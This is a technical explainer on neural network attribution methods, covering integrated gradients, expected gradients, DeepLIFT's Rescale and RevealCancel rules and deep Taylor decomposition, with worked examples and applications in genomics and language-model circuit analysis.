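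For smooth networks, textbook bounds give the rate at which the error shrinks as the number of steps, m, increases. If the gradient is taken at the right end of each step, the error falls at least in proportion to 1/m, according to a bound in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026). If it is taken at the midpoint, the error falls as 1/m². *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) confirmed the midpoint rate on a function with a known answer, where the relative error fell from 0.004 with 5 steps to about 0.000001 with 300. ReLU networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind either bound, because their gradient jumps at every bend.

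Gauss–Legendre quadrature sets both the positions and the weights of the points. With m points, it integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) used 100 such points through Captum, a software library for attribution. Feng and colleagues instead changed the network so that fewer points would give an exact result. In graph networks, which take in a set of nodes and the links between them, they replaced each ReLU with the polynomial z + θz², where θ is learned. Each of four such layers at most doubles the degree, so the output has degree at most 16, its derivatives have degree at most 15, and eight points give the exact integral. In their experiments, the gap with eight points was no larger than rounding error. Accuracy on five datasets was at most a percentage point below the ordinary network's. The guarantee covers logits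 but not probabilities, and it doesn't extend to existing networks.

For existing networks, one can place the points where the gradient changes fastest. Swain and Singhi estimated where this happens for the image classifier Inception V3, using 200 photographs. The gradient changed fastest at about α = 0.1, when the image had just become bright enough for the network to recognise. They then used the same set of positions for all other photographs. The table gives the resulting gap as a fraction of the output difference.

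| Position of the points | 16 points | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| Optimised | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |

Optimising the positions of the points helps most when there are few of them, and makes no practical difference by 128. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) also reached a given gap with fewer steps by dividing them unevenly among sections of the line. But *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), which proposed adaptive spacing for its own variant of the method, reported that it hardly changed ordinary integrated gradients. With several hundred steps, there is probably little reason to optimise their positions. The lower end of the 2017 guidance may be too few steps for some networks, since even 128 evenly spaced steps left an average gap above 5%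 for the network in the table.

Approximating the integral more precisely does not help if the integral itself is misleading. *Jacobian Scopes* found that an all-zero baseline distorted the attributions, because the gradients near that baseline were large and dominated the total. The attributions gave great weight to the first tokens and obscured the word "Columbia", on which the meaning depended.

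### Where the integral is undefined

Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for functions that are continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which covers ReLU networks. Integrated gradients can still be undefined if the function is not differentiable anywhere on the line from baseline to input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). At every point on this line x₁ equals x₂, so the function has no partial derivatives, because increasing either feature alone raises its value but decreasing either alone leaves it unchanged.

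The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) is undefined where x₁ = x₂, but a program will still return attributions for a path along that line. If it computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the ReLU's input is 0 along the whole path and it passes back no gradient, so x₂ gets the full attribution of 1. If it computes the same function as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, x₁ gets the full attribution. The attributions sum to 1 either way, so the completeness gap is zero. Replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation whose slope at 0 is one half, gives each feature 0.5.

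Exact ties can occur in the many image networks that contain max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several neighbouring values. In a patch of uniform colour, these values can stay equal along the whole path from a black baseline to the image.

### The 2017 demonstrations

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to networks for images, text and chemistry. One network grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Its attributions were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. The edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones, so the team concluded that the network was focusing on the boundaries.

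Another network classified questions by the type of answer they require, such as a number, a date or yes/no. Its attributions mostly highlighted phrases that a person writing rules by hand would also choose, such as "how many" for a number. They also suggested a new rule, that "total number" calls for a number, and showed that the network wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In the translation system, integrated gradients attributed most of the probability of the German "und" to "and", and most of the probability of "Morgen" to "morning".

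The chemistry network predicted whether a molecule would act on a given biological target. Its inputs described single atoms and pairs of atoms. For one molecule, the pairs joined by a bond contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. Such percentages are meaningful because completeness makes them shares of a known total.

Most of these results are persuasive only because they match what people expected, which a method could do without describing the network. A second chemistry network provides better evidence, because the attributions led the team to a fault that could be confirmed without them. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, which seemed odd for a network meant to take neighbours into account. The team found that the architecture did not fully combine the atom features with the pair features, so all atoms of one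 type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, with baselines drawn from a distribution D, usually the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))]

The expectation E is over both x′, drawn from D, and α, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A program can therefore draw one baseline and one point on the line, compute the gradient there, and average over many such draws, instead of computing a full integral for each baseline.

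The expected gradients attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) sets out. In the running example, suppose the baseline is (0, 0) or (2, 0) with equal probability. The first gives (1.5, −0.5) and the second (1, −1), so expected gradients gives their average, (1.25, −0.75). This sums to 0.5, which is the output of 1 minus the average baseline output of 0.5. Using the average baseline, (1, 0), would give (2, −1) because the network is not linear. With a finite number of draws, the sum is only approximately right, and the gap includes sampling error.

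*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* samples its baselines from the straight line between the original baseline and the input. If it samples them uniformly, the gradient a fraction α of the way to the input gets weight α, so points near the original baseline contribute little.

Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, where they penalised networks for undesirable attributions, such as differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. Integrated gradients would need up to hundreds of gradients per example. Expected gradients needed only one random draw, because the errors average out over many training steps. On a standard set of small photographs, a network trained with the pixel penalty was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one under heavy noise, but its accuracy on clean images was 85%, compared with 93% for the ordinary network. Expected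 gradients also beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 tests with synthetic data, though usually by a small margin, such as 3.731 against 3.667.

### Graphs and pathology slides

On a graph, a straight line from one node's features to another's passes through feature values that no node has. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the line with the shortest routes through the graph from a distant node to the node being explained, and computes one gradient at each node along the way. The attributions add up to the output difference only within each route, so with three shortest routes the exact total would be three times that difference. A route of four links also gives only a coarse, four-step approximation. On two of three real datasets, removing the nodes that this method ranked highest lowered the prediction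 more than removing those that ordinary integrated gradients ranked highest, and on the third the two methods were nearly level.

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) explains classifiers that detect tumours in tissue slides divided into patches. For a slide with a tumour, the baseline consists of patches from slides without one. The paper also replaces the output F with the squared distance between the logits at a point on the line and those at the baseline, so the attributions add up to the squared distance between the logits at the input and those at the baseline.

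The contrastive version finds the patches that make the slide differ from healthy tissue, but it loses the direction of the difference. In the running example with baseline (3, 0), integrated gradients gives x₂ a share of −1, while the contrastive version gives it +1 because the squared distance from the baseline output grows from 0 to 1.

### Components inside language models

Much of the recent work applies the integral to a model's internal components. Researchers look for circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". The direct test is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on a clean sentence and on a corrupted one, such as "The parent", then replace a single component's value in the clean run with its value from the corrupted run and record how the output changes. This takes a separate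 run for every component or connection. Even the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has about 10,000 connections, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once by multiplying the difference in each component's value by a gradient. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) explains that a single gradient fails when the component is saturated, and the resulting circuits can lack important parts. A common remedy is to average the gradient along the line from the corrupted input to the clean one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used this method for a large-scale comparison of circuits.

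There are several ways of doing this, and they are not equivalent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, distinguish three:

- Conductance moves the input along the line and, at each step, multiplies the gradient for a neuron by the neuron's change during that step.
- IG-inputs also moves the input along the line, but it averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the neuron's total change.
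- IG-activations keeps the input fixed and moves only the neuron's own value.

The network g shows the difference. Its two inner neurons are ReLU(x₁ − 1), which goes from 0 to 2, and ReLU(x₂), which goes from 0 to 1.

| Neuron | Conductance | IG-inputs | IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₂) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Of the three methods, only conductance gives values that add up to the output difference of 1. The last ReLU switches on halfway along the line, when the first neuron has risen by 0.5, so only the remaining 1.5 of its total rise of 2 affects the output. IG-inputs counts half of the total rise because the gradient is 1 for half of the line. IG-activations changes one neuron while the other stays at its final value, so it leaves out how they change together. Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled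 of the three, but recent benchmarks use the other two.

The integral may not be worth the extra computation for finding circuits. Arora and colleagues compared IG-activations, using 10 backward passes, with RelP, a method derived from relevance propagation that needs only one. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP found better circuits in almost all settings, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour nearly perfectly. On a benchmark that measures how far a circuit's behaviour departs from the whole model's, where lower is better, RelP and a single ordinary gradient both averaged 0.08 over five tasks, compared with 0.10 for IG-inputs and 0.16 for IG-activations. Ten passes are few, so integration error may account for some of the difference.

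The number of steps can also affect a study's conclusions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compared how similar the attributions were between conditions and found a difference of 0.26 with seven steps. With one step, the difference was 0.06 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It reached its full size only at four steps.

The integral can also run over quantities other than inputs or neurons. *IGU-LoRA* (2026) uses it to score a model's parameters and decide which to give the most capacity in further training. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) scales internal components up from a baseline to attribute the correctness of a reasoning chain's final answer to them. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides the probability of a word among a model's layers. To make the shares add up exactly, it replaces the gradient at each step with the observed change in the probability. But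 these changes cancel between neighbouring steps, so each layer's share is the probability read off after the layer minus the probability read off before it, regardless of the number of steps.

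## Computing DeepLIFT scores

DeepLIFT runs the baseline and the input through the network, records how much each neuron's activation differs between them, and traces the change in the output back to the features in one backward pass. Integrated gradients instead needs the gradient at many points between the two.

### Multipliers and their chain rule

Shrikumar and colleagues call the baseline the reference and write Δ for a difference from it, so Δt is a neuron's value at the actual input minus its value at the baseline. The procedure has five steps:

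1. Run the baseline through the network and record the value of every neuron.
2. Run the actual input through the network and subtract the recorded values, which gives Δ for every neuron.
3. Work out a multiplier for each connection from a neuron to one that it feeds directly, using the rules below.
4. Starting at the output, combine these multipliers layer by layer until each feature has a multiplier for the output.
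5. Multiply each feature's multiplier by the feature's own Δ.

If C(x, t) is the part of Δt that the method assigns to Δx, the multiplier is

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

The multiplier resembles a derivative, but it covers the whole change from the baseline instead of an infinitesimal one. In the saturating network s(x), the output rises by 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 0.5 and DeepLIFT attributes the full change of 1 to x.

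Step 4 uses what Shrikumar and colleagues call the chain rule for multipliers. If features xᵢ feed neurons yⱼ, which feed the output z, then

m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z)

The ordinary chain rule is a theorem about derivatives. This one is a definition, and its justification is that it preserves completeness, or summation-to-delta in DeepLIFT's vocabulary. Suppose that the contributions to each single neuron add up to that neuron's Δ. Then the contributions of the features to z add up as follows:

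Σᵢ Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ [Σᵢ Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ, yⱼ)] · m(yⱼ, z) = Σⱼ Δyⱼ · m(yⱼ, z) = Δz

The bracket equals Δyⱼ because the contributions to yⱼ are complete, and the last step holds because the contributions to z are also complete. Repeating the argument extends it to any number of layers. The argument works for any rule that is complete at each neuron, so completeness does not determine which rule to use.

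### The Linear and Rescale rules

Before its nonlinearity, a neuron computes a weighted sum y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. The bias b is the same at the baseline and at the input, so it cancels, leaving Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ. The Linear rule gives each input its own term:

C(xᵢ, y) = wᵢΔxᵢ, so m(xᵢ, y) = wᵢ

The nonlinearity that follows, such as a ReLU, has only one input, which must therefore receive the whole change. This is the Rescale rule:

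m(x, y) = Δy / Δx

As Δx approaches zero, this ratio becomes numerically unstable but approaches the derivative, so programs use the derivative there.

Rescale removes the jump in gradient times input at a ReLU with a bias of −10. When x rises from a baseline of 0 to 11, the output rises by 1, so the multiplier is 1/11 and x gets a score of 1. As x falls towards 10, its score falls smoothly to zero, and the bias gets no score at any point. Rescale also handles two inputs that saturate together, as in 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1). Between the baseline (0, 0) and this point, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 0.5 and x₁ and x₂ each get a score of 0.5.

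In the running example, the two rules give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. Each ReLU entry below shows the change in the ReLU's input, the change in its output and the resulting multiplier.

| Step | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Inner ReLU for x₁ | 0 to 3; 0 to 3; 1 | −1 to 2; 0 to 2; 2/3 |
| Inner ReLU for x₂ | 0 to 1; 0 to 1; 1 | 0 to 1; 0 to 1; 1 |
| Outer ReLU | −1 to 1; 0 to 1; 1/2 | 0 to 1; 0 to 1; 1 |
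| Share of x₁ | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Share of x₂ | 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1/2 = −0.5 | 1 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 |

DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives f the attributions (1.5, −0.5) and g the attributions (2, −1). Both pairs sum to 1, as they should, but they differ, so the method breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues built f and g to show this.

### The RevealCancel rule

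Shrikumar and colleagues found a different fault in Rescale, which they illustrated with the minimum of two numbers. A network can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the ReLU's input goes from 0 to −2 and its output stays at 0. Its multiplier is therefore 0, so only the direct contribution from x₁ remains, and the contributions are (1, 0). The researchers consider this misleading because the output depends on both numbers. The ReLU's output is zero only because x₂ cancelled x₁ inside it, which Rescale does not account for.

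The RevealCancel rule keeps positive and negative changes apart. Let Δx⁺ be the sum of the positive contributions to a nonlinearity's input and Δx⁻ the sum of the negative ones. If φ is the nonlinearity and x⁰ is its input at the baseline, the rule divides the change in its output into two parts:

Δy⁺ = ½[φ(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − φ(x⁰)] + ½[φ(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − φ(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[φ(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − φ(x⁰)] + ½[φ(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − φ(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

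Each part is the effect of adding one group of changes, averaged over the cases where the other group is absent and present, so it is a Shapley value for two players. The two parts add up to Δy. Each has its own multiplier, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ or Δy⁻/Δx⁻, whereas Rescale uses the same multiplier for both.

In the minimum example, the ReLU receives +1 from x₁ and −3 from x₂. Adding the +1 first raises the output by 1, and adding it second has no effect, so the average is Δy⁺ = 0.5. Adding the −3 first has no effect, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so Δy⁻ = −0.5. The network subtracts this ReLU's output from x₁, so x₁ scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x₂ scores 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

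People can reasonably disagree about which answer is better. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same input, for which integrated gradients also gives (1, 0) and Shapley values give an equal split, and they call preferring either one "somewhat subjective". Crediting only x₁ makes sense because it limits the output, which would stay at 1 if x₂ were 2 or 4, while crediting both makes sense because both had to rise to bring the output from 0 to 1.

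On f, the outer ReLU's input starts at −1 and changes by +3 and −1. The +3 raises the output by 2 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, for an average of 1.5. The −1 has no effect if it comes first and lowers the output by 1 if it comes second, for an average of −0.5. On g, the input starts at 0 and changes by +2 and −1, which gives the same averages. RevealCancel therefore gives (1.5, −0.5) on both networks.

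This agreement does not extend to all networks. Suppose that g had an extra neuron that copies the sum ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) and passes it to the outer ReLU. The Linear rule sorts contributions by the sign of each incoming neuron's total change, so the outer ReLU would receive a single change of +1 instead of +2 and −1. RevealCancel would have no opposing changes to separate, so it would behave like Rescale and return (2, −1), although the extra neuron never changes the output.

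Rescale has the advantage of ignoring weak signals that fail to activate a neuron. For example, if a ReLU's input is −5 at the baseline and receives changes of +6 and −4, it ends at −3. The neuron stays off, so Rescale gives both changes zero. RevealCancel gives them +0.5 and −0.5, because the +6 alone would have switched the neuron on. If such small changes are only noise, Rescale's answer is preferable.

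### The dispute over implementation invariance

The constant −1 in f and g belongs to neither feature, so a complete method has to deduct that 1 from the features' shares. In f, the constant enters the outer sum alongside both features, so Rescale halves both shares. In g, the constant is added to x₁ before x₂ enters, so Rescale deducts the full 1 from x₁'s share.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect. They argue that attributing an output means assigning credit for it to the inputs, a definition that doesn't involve how the network computes the output. They also worry that, in practice, the explanation could depend on the training run.

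*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* traces the defect to the chain rule. With derivatives, differentiating the whole function directly gives the same answer as going through its intermediate steps. The paper states that finite differences lack this property, and prints an inequality between Δf/Δg and (Δf/Δh) · (Δh/Δg). As printed, the two sides are equal whenever the differences are non-zero, because Δh cancels. The chain rule can fail for finite differences, but only when a neuron has several inputs. Rescale then multiplies all the contributions to that neuron by the same ratio, which depends on which quantities the network adds together before applying the nonlinearity.

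One reply is that an explanation of a network can legitimately depend on how the network computes its output. Two programs can return the same answers by different procedures, and someone studying the procedures wants to see the difference. Attributions to internal neurons have to depend on the implementation anyway, since two networks that compute the same function may have different neurons. On this view, the shares for f and g are right to differ, because f and g apply the threshold of 1 in different places.

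The reply justifies some dependence on the implementation, but it does not easily extend to the copying neuron, which changes the attributions without changing anything that a person studying the mechanism would care about. The worry about training runs also applies less widely than it seems to, because the most familiar ways to change a ReLU network's weights without changing its function do not affect DeepLIFT's scores under either rule. These are reordering the neurons in a layer, and doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU while halving the weights coming out. The axiom seems right for anyone who wants to know how the output depends on the inputs, and for that purpose DeepLIFT's dependence on the architecture is a drawback. For someone who wants to know how one particular network works, it is a drawback only where the dependence is arbitrary.

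### The 2017 experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on handwritten digits and on simulated DNA. For the digits, they trained a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on MNIST. It classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detector at every position. In a fully connected, or dense, layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The baseline was an all-black image.

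The test was to turn one digit into another by erasing up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), starting with those whose scores for the original digit most exceeded their scores for the target digit. Success was measured by how far the network's log-odds moved from the original digit towards the target, over 1,000 test images.

RevealCancel changed the log-odds the most, and substituting Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggested that saturation is rare on MNIST. The experiment used only 5 or 10 steps for integrated gradients, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, but going from 5 to 10 made little difference. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, was poor at telling digits apart.

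This tests fairly directly whether the scores predict the effect of removing pixels, though partly erased digits may be unlike the training data.

The DNA experiment used simulated sequences, so the correct answer was known. Certain proteins regulate genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs, and the simulation used the motifs of two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of a motif at random positions. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter had only GATA1, a quarter had only TAL1, and a quarter had neither. They trained one network to predict whether each sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained GATA1, and whether it contained TAL1.

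They then took the five best matches to each motif in every test sequence and added up the importance each method gave to the letters in each match. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores for the TAL1 question and low scores for the GATA1 question. For the question about both motifs, it should give matches to either motif high scores, and higher ones when the motifs occur together. Stronger matches should also get higher scores.

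| Method | Main result |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation times input | Gave TAL1 credit for the GATA1 question and did not show that the two motifs work together |
| Gradient times input | Scores jumped suddenly at a certain match strength, so some weak matches scored too highly; missed some TAL1 motifs for the question about both |
| Integrated gradients | Scores rose gradually, but missed some TAL1 motifs for the question about both |
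| DeepLIFT, Rescale throughout | Scores rose gradually, but missed some TAL1 motifs for the question about both |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel throughout | Missed no strong TAL1 motifs, but gave noisier scores |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale on convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the dense layer | Corrected the missed motifs with less noise |

A "missed" motif here is a strong match whose total score was zero or less in a sequence that contained both motifs.

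The way the rules work may explain why the combination in the last row gave the cleanest scores. Checking whether both motifs are present is like taking a minimum, and Rescale can give all the credit for a minimum to one input. The convolutional layers act as motif detectors, and a detector that stays off has probably received only noise, which Rescale ignores.

The planted motifs make the evidence look stronger than it is. Shrikumar and colleagues knew how they had made the labels, but they could not be sure that the network used the motifs as they expected. They also judged the noise largely by eye. When a sequence contained several copies of a motif, RevealCancel divided the credit among them, so a low score for one copy does not necessarily mean that the network responds weakly to the motif.

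### Software

Most current software offers only the Rescale rule. The original DeepLIFT code, from Anshul Kundaje's laboratory, includes both Rescale and RevealCancel. Its default setting for genomics is the combination that did best in the DNA experiment. But the laboratory tested the code with old library versions (Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14), and it supports a limited range of architectures. For other networks, the laboratory recommends newer libraries such as Captum and the DeepSHAP code, neither of which includes RevealCancel.

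These libraries replace the derivative of each nonlinearity during ordinary backpropagation. This suits Rescale, which needs one multiplier per nonlinearity. RevealCancel is harder to add this way because it needs separate multipliers for positive and negative changes. Captum's documentation page, *DeepLift*, lists Rescale as the only rule, with RevealCancel planned for later releases. The R package innsight, described in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023), implements both rules.

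Captum's source code also contains rules for operations that the 2017 paper did not cover. When a network multiplies two changing quantities or takes the smaller of them, the code averages over the two orders in which they can change, as RevealCancel does for positive and negative parts. This creates a small practical case of the implementation problem. The attributions for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) are (0.5, 0.5) if a programmer uses the built-in minimum function, but (1, 0) if the programmer writes it as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

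Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to treat max-pooling layers, where the largest value may come from one neuron at the input and another at the baseline. Captum attributes a rise in the maximum to the neuron that is largest at the input, and a fall to the neuron that is largest at the baseline, which keeps the attributions complete. Koenen and Wright offer another option, which treats the layer as average pooling during the backward pass.

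The completeness gap is a useful check for DeepLIFT too. Because DeepLIFT does not approximate an integral, any gap beyond rounding error means that the software has mishandled some operation in the network. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, part of the documentation for a genomics toolkit, demonstrates this on a model that predicts protein binding. With the correct rule, the gaps were about one millionth or less on a CPU and at most about 0.0005 on a GPU. Replacing the rule for ReLUs with the plain gradient raised them to between 1.8 and 12.1. The check cannot determine whether Rescale or RevealCancel is the better rule, since both are complete.

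### DeepLIFT in genomics

Genomics researchers still regularly use DeepLIFT on networks trained to predict a measurement from a DNA sequence, to find which letters the prediction depended on. DeepLIFT is convenient for this work because it needs one backward pass per baseline, and researchers often average the scores over many shuffled sequences used as baselines. In the tangermeme tutorial, the scores of two identical motifs in the same sequence became more alike as the number of shuffles increased.

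The largest recent example is Liu, Jessa and colleagues' atlas of human development, *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026). They measured gene activity and chromatin accessibility (how open the DNA is to proteins that bind it) in 817,740 fetal cells from 12 organs. They trained networks to predict accessibility from 2,114 letters of DNA and kept 945 networks, five for each of 189 cell types. They used DeepLIFT to score every letter and a program called TF-MoDISco to group stretches with large positive or negative scores into 508 motifs. About 97% of the motifs had positive scores, meaning they raised the predicted accessibility, while the rest had negative scores and appeared to reduce it.

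In one stretch of DNA active in the fetal liver, the scores highlighted two GATA motifs. This fits what biologists already knew, since the stretch is linked to a haemoglobin gene and GATA1 is essential for making red blood cells. Liu and colleagues could not have confirmed most of the 508 motifs this way, and 38 of them resembled nothing in existing databases.

Other studies have compared contribution scores with separate evidence. *ChromBPNet* (2025), which describes the type of network used in the atlas, examined motifs for the protein CTCF. Its scores had a correlation above 0.89 with scores from networks trained on measurements of where CTCF binds, compared with −0.1 for total accessibility. Both sets of scores came from neural networks, so the comparison might miss an error they share. *UniChrom* (2026), which predicts contacts between distant parts of the genome, compared DeepLIFT scores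 with the effects of altering the sequence. In one sequence, DeepLIFT gave high scores to letters 118 to 126, and deleting that segment changed the prediction more than deleting any other segment tested. This is better evidence that the scores reflect the network, but it covers only that sequence.

Much of this work runs on software without RevealCancel. The tangermeme toolkit for genomic deep learning (Schreiber, 2026) adapts Captum's code and uses Rescale. *Base-pair resolution conservation data improves cell type specific sequence-to-expression prediction* (2026) used the DeepSHAP code with 32 baseline sequences, chosen so that gene expression would be low. Averaging over baselines reduces the influence of any one of them, but it does not treat positive and negative changes separately, as RevealCancel does. This limitation matters when researchers use these tools to study how motifs work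 together, because Rescale sometimes missed one of the two motifs in the 2017 simulation.

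## Computing a deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition works backwards through the network as DeepLIFT does, but it uses a separate root point for each neuron instead of one baseline for the whole network. A neuron's relevance is zero at its root point, and different choices of root point lead to different rules for dividing the relevance.

### Expanding the whole network at once

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a flat surface that has the function's value and gradient at some point x̃:

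F(x) = F(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + ε

The remainder ε is whatever the flat surface misses. If x̃ is a root, F(x̃) is zero, and each term of the sum can serve as the relevance of one feature:

Rᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Montavon and colleagues look for the root nearest to x, because they want one that lacks the detected object but otherwise differs from x as little as possible. If x is a photograph of a building, for example, the root could be the same photograph with only the building blurred. For a smooth function, the gradient at the nearest root points towards x, so no feature gets negative relevance.

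One problem is that ε is not assigned to any feature. For example, if F(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2), the output at x = 3 is 2 + 1 = 3. The nearest root is x = 1, and the slope just above it is 1, so x gets a relevance of 1 × (3 − 1) = 2. The remaining 1 is ε. It comes from the second ReLU, which is off at the root and so adds nothing to the slope there. Finding the nearest root of a large network also takes a slow search that may fail.

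### A root for each neuron

Expanding each ReLU separately avoids both problems in this example. The first ReLU has its root at 1 and contributes 2, and the second has its root at 2 and contributes 1, for a total of 3.

Montavon and colleagues develop this idea on a network with one hidden layer, whose output is the sum of its neurons:

hⱼ = ReLU(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ), with bⱼ ≤ 0, and F = Σⱼ hⱼ

1. Set the relevance of the output to F(x).
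2. Expand F as a function of the hidden neurons. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their sum is zero only if they are all zero. That is the root, and every slope is 1, so neuron j gets relevance Rⱼ = hⱼ.
3. Treat Rⱼ as a function of the features. Choose a direction v, move from x in the opposite direction until the neuron's output reaches zero, and expand Rⱼ at that point.
4. Add up the relevance that each feature receives from all the neurons.

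In step 3, moving a distance t lowers the ReLU's input by t · Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ, so it reaches zero when t = Rⱼ / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ. Feature i has then changed by t · vᵢ, and the slope for that feature is wᵢⱼ. (The ReLU bends exactly at the root, and the method uses the slope on the active side.) Feature i therefore receives

(vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ vₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The fractions add up to 1, so this step conserves relevance whichever direction we choose. Montavon and colleagues choose the direction according to the values the inputs can take.

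| Rule | Permitted inputs | Direction vᵢ | Shares of Rⱼ are proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | Any number | wᵢⱼ | wᵢⱼ² |
| z⁺ | Zero or above | xᵢ if wᵢⱼ > 0, otherwise 0 | xᵢwᵢⱼ if wᵢⱼ > 0, otherwise 0 |
| zᴮ | From lᵢ ≤ 0 to hᵢ ≥ 0 | xᵢ − lᵢ if wᵢⱼ > 0, xᵢ − hᵢ if wᵢⱼ < 0 | wᵢⱼ times the direction |

The w²-rule finds the nearest root by moving the inputs along the direction of the neuron's weights, where their weighted sum changes fastest. That root may have impossible values, such as a pixel darker than black. The z⁺-rule suits inputs from ReLUs. It shrinks inputs with positive weights towards zero and leaves the others unchanged. The zᴮ-rule suits pixels and moves each one towards the permitted value that would reduce the neuron's output most.

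Requiring biases to be zero or negative ensures that the z⁺- and zᴮ-rules find a root within the permitted range. Once the inputs with positive weights have fallen to zero, no positive term remains to keep the neuron active. With a positive bias, such a root may not exist. For example, ReLU(x + 1) never falls below 1 if x cannot be negative.

All three rules give only non-negative relevance. Montavon and colleagues require both this property, positivity, and conservation, and call a method that has both "consistent". Together, the two properties ensure that the map is empty when the network detects nothing, rather than containing positive and negative relevance that cancel. But requiring positivity also means assuming that nothing in the input counts against the output.

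These formulas closely resemble the older rules of layer-wise relevance propagation. Its basic rule, the z-rule, divides relevance in proportion to xᵢwᵢⱼ, whatever the sign, and corresponds to the direction v = x. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, weighting them by α and −β, with α − β = 1. When α = 1 and β = 0, it is the z⁺-rule.

### The running example

At (3, 1), the inner neurons of f output 3 and 1. The outer ReLU weights these by 1 and −1 and adds a bias of −1, so its output, and therefore its relevance, is 1.

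| Rule | Direction | Root | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺ | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| w² | (1, −1) | (2.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| z | (3, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

Each inner ReLU has only one input and passes its relevance on unchanged, so these are also the attributions of x₁ and x₂.

All three pairs sum to 1. The z⁺-rule reaches f = 0 by lowering x₁ alone, so it assigns all the relevance to x₁. The w²-rule reaches f = 0 partly by raising x₂ from 1 to 1.5, so it assigns x₂ positive relevance for not being higher. Neither result shows that x₂ lowers the output, and no rule that requires nonnegative relevances could. The z-rule does show this, and it agrees with integrated gradients here because its root is the point where the straight line from (0, 0) crosses the bend in f.

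The permitted range does not determine which root to use, since none of the three roots contains a negative number. Changing the range alone can also change the result. For this neuron, the zᴮ-rule gives (0.6, 0.4) with inputs between 0 and 3, but (0.25, 0.75) with inputs between 0 and 10, because x₂ can then rise further.

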